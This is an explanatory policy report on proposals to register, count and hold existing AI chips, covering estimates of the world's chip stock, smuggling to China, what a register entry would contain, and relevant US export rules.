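# Registering, counting and holding the AI chips that already exist

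## What the proposals ask for

A chip registry is an official record of which AI chips exist, who holds them and where they are. Since 2023 researchers, mostly in the United States and Britain, have proposed several designs. Some are meant to curb smuggling. Others are meant to let governments check that their rivals are keeping an agreement on AI, and the most far-reaching would support a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than people at every cognitive task. All of them face the same obstacle, which is that buyers have already installed millions of chips and most of the existing stock has no central record. Some owners have since leased out their chips, resold them or sent them for repair, and smugglers have carried others across borders.

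### Why chips, and in what unit

An AI chip, or AI accelerator, is a processor for the very large matrix calculations used to train and run AI models. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known examples. The developer of a leading model links thousands or tens of thousands of these chips. This linking distinguishes them from the graphics cards in gaming computers, which can do arithmetic quickly but exchange data with one another more slowly.

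Regulators look to chips because they are easier to monitor than models or training. A trained model is a file of numbers. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) points out that once the file exists, people can copy it undetectably and run it on consumer graphics cards. An observer outside a data centre also can't easily tell whether its owner is training a useful model or a harmful one, since both take the same machines. OpenAI researchers wrote in 2020 that chips consist of materials that are "countable, trackable, and inspectable". The magazine Asterisk quoted that line in 2023 in a plain-language case for a registry. The article noted that fewer than two dozen facilities in the world could make advanced AI chips, and that manufacturers already mark each chip with a unique number that is relatively hard to remove. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an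 NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) compares the supply chain with that of nuclear technology. Each of the sensitive goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making an AI chip depend on one to three companies.

This concentration makes it easy to count chips when they leave the factory, but it helps much less with chips that were sold, say, three years ago. *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), noted that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US office that enforces export controls, had no reliable way of knowing where exported AI chips were supposed to be.

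Counting also needs a unit, because successive generations of chips differ greatly in speed. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, which expresses any chip's computing power as a multiple of one Nvidia H100. The most exact definition comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US research organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence and has drafted a treaty for the purpose. In that draft, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, start from the H100's rate of 989 trillion floating-point operations (FLOP, single arithmetic steps) per second on 16-bit numbers. Multiplying the rate by the length of the numbers in bits gives a measure called Total Processing Performance, or TPP:

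989 × 16 = 15,824

A chip with half that TPP counts as half an H100-equivalent.

The same draft applies the duty to declare and be monitored to any "covered cluster", a set of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents of computing capacity or more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the total for 16 H100s. Chips count as a set if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if their owner has networked them to work on a task together. Two servers with eight H100s each are therefore not covered, but three in one building are, even if they are not connected. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares 16 H100-equivalents to the cluster of a well-funded university lab and rates one H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the threshold equals about 50 to 160 ordinary PCs. Scher and colleagues chose to measure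 whole sets partly because they see no clear boundary between AI chips and other advanced chips.

A registry is a paper record of chips, an inventory is a physical count in one place on one day, and custody means keeping the chips under seals, cameras or guards so that their removal would be noticed. If a cloud company registers 2,000 chips and then quietly ships 500 of them elsewhere, the registry still shows 2,000. An inventory would reveal the gap only if the chips were missing on the day of the count, and a company with enough warning might borrow 500 chips to fill the racks. Under custody, the company can still own and use its chips.

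### From location checks to monitored facilities

The lightest proposals leave the chips where they are and require only evidence that they have not been moved somewhere forbidden. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The estimate comes from a simulation that extrapolates from known cases, so it is uncertain. The paper recommended that chip designers add software that lets owners prove a chip is not in China, and that BIS make periodic proof a condition of import. The Chip Security Act would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised places. The bill was moving through the US Congress in April 2026, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).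 CNAS also wanted a duty to notify BIS of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership, but none of these measures would cover chips that have never left the United States.

The think tank's earlier paper had gone further and proposed a central registry of exported chips. Owners would report every chip they resold, destroyed or lost. Every two weeks BIS would draw chip numbers at random from the registry and give the owners short notice to produce those chips. The cheapest way would be to mail them to one of 30 US commercial offices around the world, where staff would check the number and look for tampering. An owner who failed to send the chip in time could expect an investigation. CNAS put the running cost at about $11 million a year and suggested exempting purchases of eight chips or fewer, as long as that part of the market stayed small.

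Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement" would make such a registry the first stage of an international regime. The United States and its allies would give each state-of-the-art chip a unique identity and log its transfers from fabrication to destruction. Belfield thinks reports from six companies would be an adequate minimum: Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The second stage adds random audits and a "chain of custody", a paper trail that makes the last recorded holder answerable if a chip disappears. Security features on the chips themselves come next. In the last stage, the participating states withhold advanced chips from any country that does not submit to an international AI agency, much as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ties nuclear exports to inspection. Belfield acknowledges that excluded states might see this as an unfair division of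 the world, and that China might see it as another hostile act, but he points out that the existing controls cut China off without offering any way back.

Belfield draws partly on earlier work by Shavit, who wanted every chip accounted for so that governments could enforce rules on the training of large models. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in its memory, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips to see whether any had taken part in a forbidden training run. The sampling would miss training done on undisclosed chips, so the countries that produce chips would have to monitor the supply chain to ensure that nobody could acquire chips in secret and understate their total.

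Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes how this accounting could work between states. In his hypothetical treaty, governments report to an international organisation the existence, location, technical specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip and of the machines that make them. They keep data-centre-quality chips only in factories, data centres, storage sites and facilities that destroy old chips, with limited time in transit between them. Inspectors would ask to see randomly chosen chips, count the chips in server rooms and look for rooms missing from the building plans. Baker says he is not recommending the scheme. He wanted to show that methods already used in nuclear arms control could verify chip accounts reliably, and he counts at least five independent ways in which his system might catch a state that used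 many chips at an undeclared site.

MIRI's draft agreement asks for the most. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitors runs above 10²² FLOP. To make the ban enforceable, each member would have to find all covered clusters on its territory within months and move them into facilities declared to the coalition's technical body. A register would list the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and the equipment that connects them. Every planned transfer would need approval, and even a broken chip would count as working until the technical body certified its destruction.

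The "consolidation" the draft calls for is less drastic than it sounds. Large data centres would stay where they are, in private hands, with inspectors on the premises. Smaller clusters may have to move into a bigger data centre, where their owners would continue to use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues concede that no chips would need to move if they had dependable controls that worked from a distance. But they judge that such controls would take two to five years to develop, and until then they regard consolidation as the only feasible option short of physically destroying the chips. They also write that the political will for their agreement does not exist today.

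| Proposal | Aim | Chips covered | Who keeps the register | Do chips move? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, 2025 | Stop smuggling to China | Exported chips under US controls | No full register; BIS receives notices and proofs of location | No |
| CNAS, 2023 | Stop smuggling to China | Exported chips under US controls, perhaps without purchases of eight or fewer | BIS | Only single chips, posted for inspection |
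| Belfield | Keep advanced chips from states without approved AI regulation | State-of-the-art chips from fabrication to destruction | The United States and its allies | No, but exports to outsiders stop |
| Shavit | Verify rules on large training runs | Specialised data-centre chips, no consumer devices | Chip-producing countries monitor the supply chain | No |
| Baker | Verify a treaty on AI (hypothetical) | Every cutting-edge AI chip | An international organisation | Data-centre chips must stay in permitted types of site |
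| Scher and colleagues | Enforce a halt | All clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | The coalition's technical body, from national registers | Large sites stay; small clusters may move |

### How complete the register has to be

A register's purpose determines which chips it must cover and how many can go missing unnoticed. A register for export enforcement can leave out domestic data centres and tolerate some leakage, since a few dozen smuggled chips are not enough for a national AI programme. In its 2023 paper, CNAS took 10,000 smuggled chips, about the size of a large training cluster, as the quantity worth detecting. If 10,000 chips out of a million were missing, each random check would have a one in a hundred chance of picking a missing chip, and 229 checks would all fail to pick one only about one time in ten. If 229 checks find nothing missing, inspectors can therefore be 90 per cent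 confident that no loss of that size has occurred.

The number of checks depends heavily on the assumption that 10,000 chips are missing. Under MIRI's draft, 17 H100s are enough to make a covered cluster, and with 17 missing chips the same formula gives about 135,000 checks. Inspectors can also only draw numbers that are in the register, so they will never draw a chip that was never entered. This is the main problem for the existing stock. It is tolerable for new exports, because the manufacturer's sales records can fill the register from the start.

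Treaty verification covers the chips that export enforcement leaves out, including those of the governments that designed the treaty. Its designers also have to assume that a party may be cheating with the resources of a state. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) wrote that such a party might hide unauthorised training runs or unauthorised data centres. They listed tracking chip locations as one of ten methods for finding them, along with satellite images, energy monitoring, inspections and whistleblowers. No government would accept its rival's register on trust, and the nuclear record supports this caution. Baker recounts that International Atomic Energy Agency inspections originally concentrated on the facilities that states had declared and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones.

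There is less agreement on how small a hidden stock of chips a treaty must be able to find. To estimate inspection costs, Baker assumed in 2023 that a serious violation would take 10,000 to 100,000 chips running for a year. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computation needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. If the trend held, a task that needed 10,000 chips in 2023 would need about 370 of the same chips three years later, and a register complete enough to reveal a hidden stock of 10,000 could easily miss one of 370. To slow this trend, the draft by Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better algorithms, which is one of its most contentious parts.

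A halt leaves the least room for gaps, and the proposals disagree about how much old chips matter in that case. Shavit acknowledges that governments might be unable to locate many of the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold by 2023, but expects those chips to matter less as newer ones outpace them. Belfield similarly calls advanced chips hard to stockpile. Scher and colleagues disagree, arguing that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world total.

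Each position seems right for its own purpose. A country that wants to compete at the frontier has to keep buying chips, and its old ones lose value as the frontier moves. But a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP sets a fixed limit. On the draft's assumptions about speed and utilisation, 1,000 hidden H100s would pass it in about twelve days, whether in 2025 or 2030. Anyone who wants a halt therefore cannot wait for existing chips to become obsolete, while an export-control office more or less can.

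Even so, the draft does not require every chip to be registered. Sets of chips below the threshold may stay outside declared facilities, provided that their owners do not combine them or rotate them between sites to defeat monitoring. Governments need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent and to detect new clusters assembled from these loose chips. Scher and colleagues considered requiring formal registration of all such chips and sales but left it out. They do not expect many loose chips to be unaccounted for once governments have catalogued the clusters, though nobody has yet counted the loose chips, and they rely on whistleblowers to report new clusters. Baker's hypothetical treaty would require every cutting-edge chip to be registered, though its inspections are designed only to catch a state that hides many of them.

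## How many AI chips exist and who holds them

No one has counted the world's AI chips directly, so the public figures are estimates, mostly based on sales. The fullest set comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that compiles data on the AI industry. According to its 2026 essay *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the combined computing power of roughly 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. The essay's rough guess is that 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the time, assuming a chip takes about three months to go from sale to operation.

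### What the count includes

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind the total, covers five designers: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and China's Huawei. The Nvidia figures are the most certain. Epoch starts from the company's reported revenue, fills in prices and models from analysts' and press reports, and checks the result against shipment totals Nvidia has disclosed. It has least confidence in the figures for Amazon's Trainium chips, which are based on indirect evidence. Most of its 90 per cent ranges extend about a factor of 1.5 above and below the central estimate.

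Two corrections from the spring of 2026 show how large the errors in these estimates can be. In March, Epoch AI (2026) cut its estimate of Amazon's Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after switching to volumes that Amazon had disclosed. In April, Epoch AI (2026) found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the category of unnamed owners, which had inflated the world total by around a million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent.

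A sales count also differs from what an inspector would find in data centres. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains that Nvidia and the other vendors record a sale when they deliver to their immediate customer, which may be a company that assembles servers. The chips can then take weeks or months to reach a working data centre. If the guess of 16 million is right, some 4 million H100-equivalents were in that pipeline at the end of 2025, and a register based only on declarations from data centres would have missed them. Epoch does not count unsold chips in Nvidia's inventory.

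### Chips and H100-equivalents

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the stock at 20.2 million "frontier AI chips", citing Epoch, and assigns 1.12 million of them to China. The unit must be H100-equivalents, because Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million of a single model, Nvidia's H20, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?* by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. An H20 has about 15 per cent of an H100's arithmetic speed, so those 1.5 million chips amount to some 224,000 H100-equivalents, which fits within the 1.12 million.

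The total of 20 million H100-equivalents, which is for the end of 2025, is also out of date. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the combined computing power of all AI chips sold grew 2.6 times in the year to mid-2026. At that pace, the total would have reached about 32 million in the middle of 2026 and about 40 million by the end of September. These are extrapolations, but a recent delivery figure makes them plausible. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Google's supplier Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, equivalent to 2 million H100s, or a tenth of all the computing power sold up to the end of 2025. The figures for owners below are for the end of 2025 unless another date is given.

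Epoch AI converts a holding into H100 equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. Its *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives the H100's speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second. MIRI's draft treaty starts from 16-bit speed instead, but the difference rarely matters because most chips run twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers.

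Suppose a cloud company holds five types of chip, bought at different times. The conversion factors come from ChinaTalk's figures, rounded to two decimals.

| Chip | Number held | H100-equivalents per chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (2020) | 1,000 | 0.32 | 320 |
| Nvidia H100 | 500 | 1.00 | 500 |
| Nvidia H20 (made for China) | 2,000 | 0.15 | 300 |
| Nvidia B200 | 400 | 2.50 | 1,000 |
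| Huawei Ascend 910C | 200 | 0.77 | 154 |
| Total | 4,100 | | 2,274 |

The 400 B200s make up a tenth of this company's chips but 44 per cent of its computing power, while the H20s make up almost half of the chips but 13 per cent of the power. An inspector who found 400 chips missing would need to know which models they were to work out how much computing power was missing.

A known weakness of the H100-equivalent is that it measures only arithmetic, while running a finished model also depends on memory and on how fast chips exchange data. ChinaTalk argues that the H20, with its large memory bandwidth, may be better than an H100 at running models. In Li's comparison of new chips, arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times, while Epoch's estimate of the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times. On arithmetic alone, an owner could keep about 100 H20s in one room without reaching the limit of 16 H100-equivalents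 in MIRI's draft, but far fewer would reach the draft's separate limit on memory.

### Designers, owners and countries

Nvidia designed the chips that provide more than 60 per cent of the computing power in Epoch AI's data. Google's TPUs probably come second. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds around a quarter of all the computing power sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that comes from its own TPUs. The TPUs Google holds therefore make up nearly a fifth of the world total.

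Ownership is similarly concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Declarations from these five companies could therefore cover about 14 million H100-equivalents. Belfield's minimum of six reporting companies looks reasonable given these figures, at least for capacity. Four of his six are among these five owners, and the other two, Nvidia and TSMC, would report what they make and sell.

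The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Oracle, Amazon and Google. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together were probably using fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Ownership can also be shared. Some of the capacity that Epoch lists under one technology company belongs partly to a data-centre developer or to outside investors through a joint venture, and owners may pledge chips as security for loans. Epoch assigns ownership without legal criteria, but an official register would need them.

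The location of chips matters more to a government than their ownership, because it can send inspectors only to sites on its own territory. Epoch estimates location from customs records and domestic production figures. It finds that about 72 per cent of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays the same data, puts China's share of the number of chips higher, at 18 per cent, because many of its chips are slow. It puts the American share of new capacity at 60 to 63 per cent a year between 2022 and 2024 and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. A register that covered only the United States and China, the two countries that would lead MIRI's coalition, would include over 80 per cent of the world's AI computing power.

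### How the chips are spread across sites

Epoch AI's list of the largest AI sites over time begins with a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, which had 80,000 H100-equivalents in August 2024. By June 2025 the record was 300,000, at the data centre Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. The record has doubled about every seven months. Matching New Carlisle's June 2025 total would take nearly 19,000 clusters at MIRI's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents.

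Pilz and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, assembled the main public dataset on AI supercomputers, with about 500 entries. The United States accounted for about three quarters of the dataset's computing power and China for about 15 per cent. They calculated that, if trends continued, the leading system of 2030 would contain 2 million chips and draw 9 gigawatts. But the dataset covers only an estimated 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity, and its coverage of China is especially thin. Federal Reserve staff (2026) who used the Chinese entries treated them as a lower bound.

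Most AI chips probably sit in a few sites, as is widely believed, but this has not been proven. Lists of known sites overrepresent big ones, which are easier to find because they need permits and show up in satellite images. Epoch's catalogue of large data centres covers about 15 per cent of the world stock, or 3 million H100-equivalents. Ownership data provide better evidence of concentration. The five biggest owners hold 14 million H100-equivalents. If their sites held 50,000 each on average, they would have fewer than 300 sites. That average is an assumption, but the five companies could supply the real figure within days.

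There is hardly any information about small holders of AI chips. No public dataset includes a university with three servers, or a hospital or trading firm with a few racks. Such holders may have little of the world's computing power, but they could make up most of the entries in the register if the threshold were 16 H100-equivalents.

### China's stock

Estimates of China's AI chip stock depend heavily on sources that no company reports. ChinaTalk added up the stock from the supply side and included the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

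| Part of China's stock | Chips | H100-equivalents | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from Nvidia and AMD | 2.0 million | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 0.4 million | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made by Chinese companies | 2.4 million | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented in data centres abroad | not given | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

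The legal imports are the best-documented part, since the sellers are listed companies that report their revenue. Chinese production is less certain. Huawei supplied about 1.25 million chips, or about 700,000 H100-equivalents. Nine smaller Chinese makers, including Cambricon and Alibaba's chip unit T-Head, sold about 1.2 million more. Epoch's world total excludes these nine makers' chips, which add only about 200,000 H100-equivalents, or 1 per cent of the stock, but a Chinese register would still have to include every one. ChinaTalk doubts whether Chinese chips reach their advertised speeds. If they do not, the table overstates this row.

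A second ChinaTalk author, Nick Corvino, worked from the demand side, estimating how much computing power Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users. He also arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. The two authors say they compared notes only after finishing. The agreement is encouraging, but some of it may be luck, since the supply-side estimate alone ranges from 1.8 to 4.8 million. The supply-side author claims confidence only in the order of magnitude.

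A reader of the article pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. If that figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, it equals about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.8 million total of the table's first three rows. If it is for 8-bit arithmetic, it equals about 800,000, and the official count would leave out much of what ChinaTalk believes is in the country.

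The rented capacity needs separate treatment because the chips are not in China. A register by location would list them in Malaysia or the United States, and a register by owner would often list them under a foreign cloud company, so adding them to a world total would count them twice. Outsiders also know least about these chips. iG's *Como empresas de IA da China contornam sanções para obter chips* (2026) reports an October 2026 estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that by the end of the year about 24 per cent of China's computing power would come from data centres abroad, three quarters of them in South-East Asia. ChinaTalk's table implies 36 per cent. The think tank complained that cloud providers rarely reveal who their customers are, and ChinaTalk could not find out either when it asked the four biggest American providers.

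### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about 3 per cent of the world stock and roughly a third of the computing power inside China. Epoch reached this estimate by measuring the flow from both ends.

At the export end, Epoch added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had made public, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the total to allow for allegations that might be false and chips that might never have reached China, and raised it by much more to allow for undetected smuggling. Epoch assumed that about a quarter of all diversion is detected, with a range of 10 to 80 per cent, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its median estimate was 530,000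 H100-equivalents.

For its estimate from the Chinese side, Epoch multiplied the number of grey-market sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year, a method it borrowed from CNAS. Press reports suggest there were between 38 and 150 sellers in 2024, and each could have sold anywhere from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. After Epoch added chips that bypass these sellers, its median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents. It averaged this with its export-side estimate, giving the export side more weight.

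The estimates from the two ends roughly agree, which is somewhat reassuring, but less so than if they were independent, because both draw on several of the same press investigations. Epoch acknowledges that averaging them also makes the final range narrower than either original range. The assumed detection rate matters most at the export end, where a rate of 10 per cent implies eight times as much smuggling as 80 per cent. Epoch concedes that the evidence does not show which rate is closer to the truth.

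CNAS's median of 140,000 smuggled chips looks far lower than 660,000, but it covers one year and counts chips. Like for like, the estimates are close. Epoch's comparison gives these medians:

| | 2024, chips | 2024, H100-equivalents | 2025, chips | 2025, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 | 103,000 | | |
| ChinaTalk | | | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 | 159,000 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

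Much of the remaining gap comes from the assumed mix of chip models. Epoch assumes that smugglers carried more H100s and fewer of the older A100s in 2024 than CNAS assumes, and more of the fast B200s in 2025 than ChinaTalk assumes. None of these estimates is stable. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents because of a single case, in which American prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware.

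### Failed and retired chips

Neither Epoch nor ChinaTalk subtracts chips that have burned out or been scrapped, and neither gives a failure rate. Epoch says only that AI hardware generally lasts several years, that its exact lifetime is disputed, and that many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service.

An estimate of total AI computing power can ignore retired chips with limited error while the stock is growing quickly. By Epoch AI's figures, new capacity has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, chips more than two years old make up about a sixth of the computing power (1 ÷ 2.5²), so scrapping all of them at once would reduce the total by only that much. The Russian trade-press article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), also citing Epoch, reports that the Blackwell generation supplied half of the world's peak AI computing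 power by mid-2026, though Nvidia began shipping it in volume only at the very end of 2024.

Dead chips are harder to ignore in a registry. At the same growth rate, the average unit of capacity is about a year old. If 5 per cent of chips failed each year (an illustrative rate), about a million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would no longer work. That is more than Epoch's median estimate of all the chips smuggled to China. A chip thrown away without a record can't be distinguished on paper from one that was hidden.

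### Chips with no known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents to a named company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, Chinese owners hold 1.12 million and "other" owners hold 3.36 million. The "other" category includes both smaller companies whose names are public and owners Epoch cannot identify. Epoch has no full breakdown of the category, so Koopmanschap and Barten estimate only loosely that "hundreds of thousands to millions of chips" have no known owner.

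Some of the smuggled chips are probably in the "other" category. The 1.12 million for China is close to the sum of ChinaTalk's figures for legal purchases and Huawei's production, which leaves no room for smuggled chips. Smuggled Nvidia chips are still in the world total because Nvidia recorded their first sale, usually to a buyer outside China. If all 660,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch's median estimate had gone first to small or unidentified buyers, they would make up about a fifth of the "other" category.

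The 3.36 million is also a remainder, so errors in the world total or in the named companies' holdings carry over into it. If those holdings stayed the same, a world total 10 per cent lower would cut it to about 1.3 million, and one 10 per cent higher would raise it to 5.4 million. An authority with legal powers could get a better figure by asking manufacturers and server makers, which know the first buyer of most chips even where Epoch does not. Until one does, the best public figure for the stock with no identified owner is somewhere below 3.4 million H100-equivalents, or up to a sixth of everything sold by the end of 2025.

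## What a holder must declare, and under what legal duty

Article V of MIRI's draft treaty specifies a register entry most fully. Each member state would send the coalition's technical body its first list of covered clusters within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, and an update at least every 90 days after that. Any planned transfer, even within one country, would need 14 days' notice, though in an emergency a holder could move chips first and report as soon as practicable.

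### One entry, field by field

Suppose a drug company keeps three servers, each with eight H100s, in one room, and the agreement takes effect on 1 January 2027. The company's entry would have five fields.

| Field | Sample entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Street address, hall 2, racks 14 to 16 | An inspector can walk to the chips |
| Type | Nvidia H100, 80 gigabytes of memory | Fixes the conversion to H100-equivalents |
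| Quantity | 24 chips in 3 servers; 1,920 gigabytes in all | Decides whether the cluster is covered |
| Identifiers | 24 chip numbers and 3 server numbers | Distinguishes these H100s from any others |
| Interconnects | 400 gigabits per second between servers | Shows whether the servers can work as one machine |

The government's list is due by 1 May, so the company has to file some weeks earlier. The next update is due by 30 July. If the company wants to sell a server and ship it on 1 September, it must give notice by 18 August.

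That sale would leave the company with two servers, too few for a covered cluster, so those two would drop out of the register. Scher and colleagues forbid splitting up a cluster to escape the duty, but the records of an honest sale would look the same, so the technical body would have to judge the company's motive before approving the transfer.

Article V has no field for the owner or for the customer who uses the chips. Without the owner's name, an authority that found a chip missing would not know whom to ask.

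### Chips, servers or racks

A holder could list chips, boards, servers or whole racks. Nvidia mounts eight H100s on one board inside a server, and its GB200 NVL72 puts 72 newer chips in one rack. At 2.5 H100-equivalents per chip, that rack equals about 180 H100s, or about eleven times the treaty threshold.

A register that lists every chip, grouped by server and rack, is longer than one that lists only racks, but it records which chips each rack holds. If the register listed only racks, a technician could swap a faulty chip for a spare without changing the entry, and a smuggler could take out good chips and put dead ones in their place. The extra paperwork is modest for working machines, because Nvidia's standard management software reads out each chip's serial number and an operator can export the list, but someone has to scan boxed chips by hand. The law would also have to define a chip,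 since a B200 consists of two pieces of silicon in one package.

The serial number is the weakest part of the entry. People can scrape off a printed number or copy it onto another chip, and a number read out by software is only as reliable as the computer reporting it. Newer chips can be identified more reliably by a secret key, which the maker stores in the chip during manufacture and links to it with a signed certificate. When an inspector sends a random number, the chip signs it with the key, which a chip with a copied label can't do. Nvidia has built such keys into its data-centre GPUs since the H100, and an inspector can run the test remotely.

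Many older chips have no such key, so a register of the existing stock also needs serial numbers, if only to match chips with sales records. Relying on the keys also means trusting the manufacturer. A Chinese inspector who checked an H100, for example, would be relying on a certificate from an American company. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists untrusted suppliers among the severe problems facing security features built into chips, and says that states may have to replace insecure chips.

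### Who files

Article V puts the duty on governments, and each would have to decide who reports to it. Several companies may be involved with the same chip, and none of them knows everything about it.

| Possible filer | Usually knows | May not know |
|---|---|---|
| Owner that runs its own chips | Invoices, models, serial numbers, location | Little, if its records are in order |
| Lessor | The contract and the chips delivered under it | Whether the lessee has moved them |
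| Operator of a shared data centre | Address, rooms, power supply | What a tenant's servers contain and who uses them |
| Cloud customer | Its own workload and the capacity it rents | Which physical chips do the work |

The company in physical possession of a chip is the best choice to make the main filing, because it can produce the chip when an inspector asks. In a shared data centre, that is usually the tenant whose servers stand in the racks. The owner should confirm the entry, so that a lessee can't declare chips it has already passed on. Cloud customers are a poor choice for filing an inventory, because a provider can move their work between machines within minutes. However, an authority that wants to know who is training what will need their names.

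Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, says that confidentiality agreements bind most data centre operators in Malaysia, and that operators who only rent out space may know little about the chips' final users (*Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*, The Straits Times, 2026).

### What American law can demand

The United States came close to a reporting duty for its own data centres in 2024. President Biden had ordered the Commerce Department to collect reports on large clusters in his executive order on AI, and in September 2024 BIS proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. The duty fell on companies that acquired, developed or possessed a cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed, more than 6,000 times MIRI's threshold. Under the order, companies were to report each cluster's existence,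 location and total computing power, but would not have had to list its chips.

That same month, Belfield treated the duty as established and expected it to expand into usage reports and audits. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS finalized the rule.

Export law is the main power that remains. It reaches beyond American territory because, under the foreign direct product rule, the United States also claims jurisdiction over chips made abroad with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Recipients with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if certain reports are filed.

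Lawyers disagree about who has to file those reports. *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (Katten, 2026) says the recipients must report every month, while *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) says the duty falls on the exporter or whoever passes the chips on. The difference matters for a registry because a seller can report the chips it delivered, but only the recipient can report which ones it still has.

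The rule also requires a licence when a supplier knows that a data centre, anywhere in the world, will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other restricted countries. Using the H100's rating from the treaty draft:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

This part of the rule can apply to chips already installed. A foreign data centre that later starts renting that much capacity to a Chinese company needs authorisation at that point (The National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Suppliers must obtain and keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers, and Katten warns that if a data centre refuses to provide the information, BIS will presume that the supplier knew of a forbidden use. BIS could learn a good deal about installed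 chips from the licence applications, although these requirements do not create a register.

A licence condition binds only those who need a licence, and the same rule reduced their number by formally rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS had never enforced. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that more targeted controls replace the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, and that BIS has also dropped its authorisation scheme for approved foreign data centres. Under worldwide licensing, BIS could have attached a reporting condition to almost every export.

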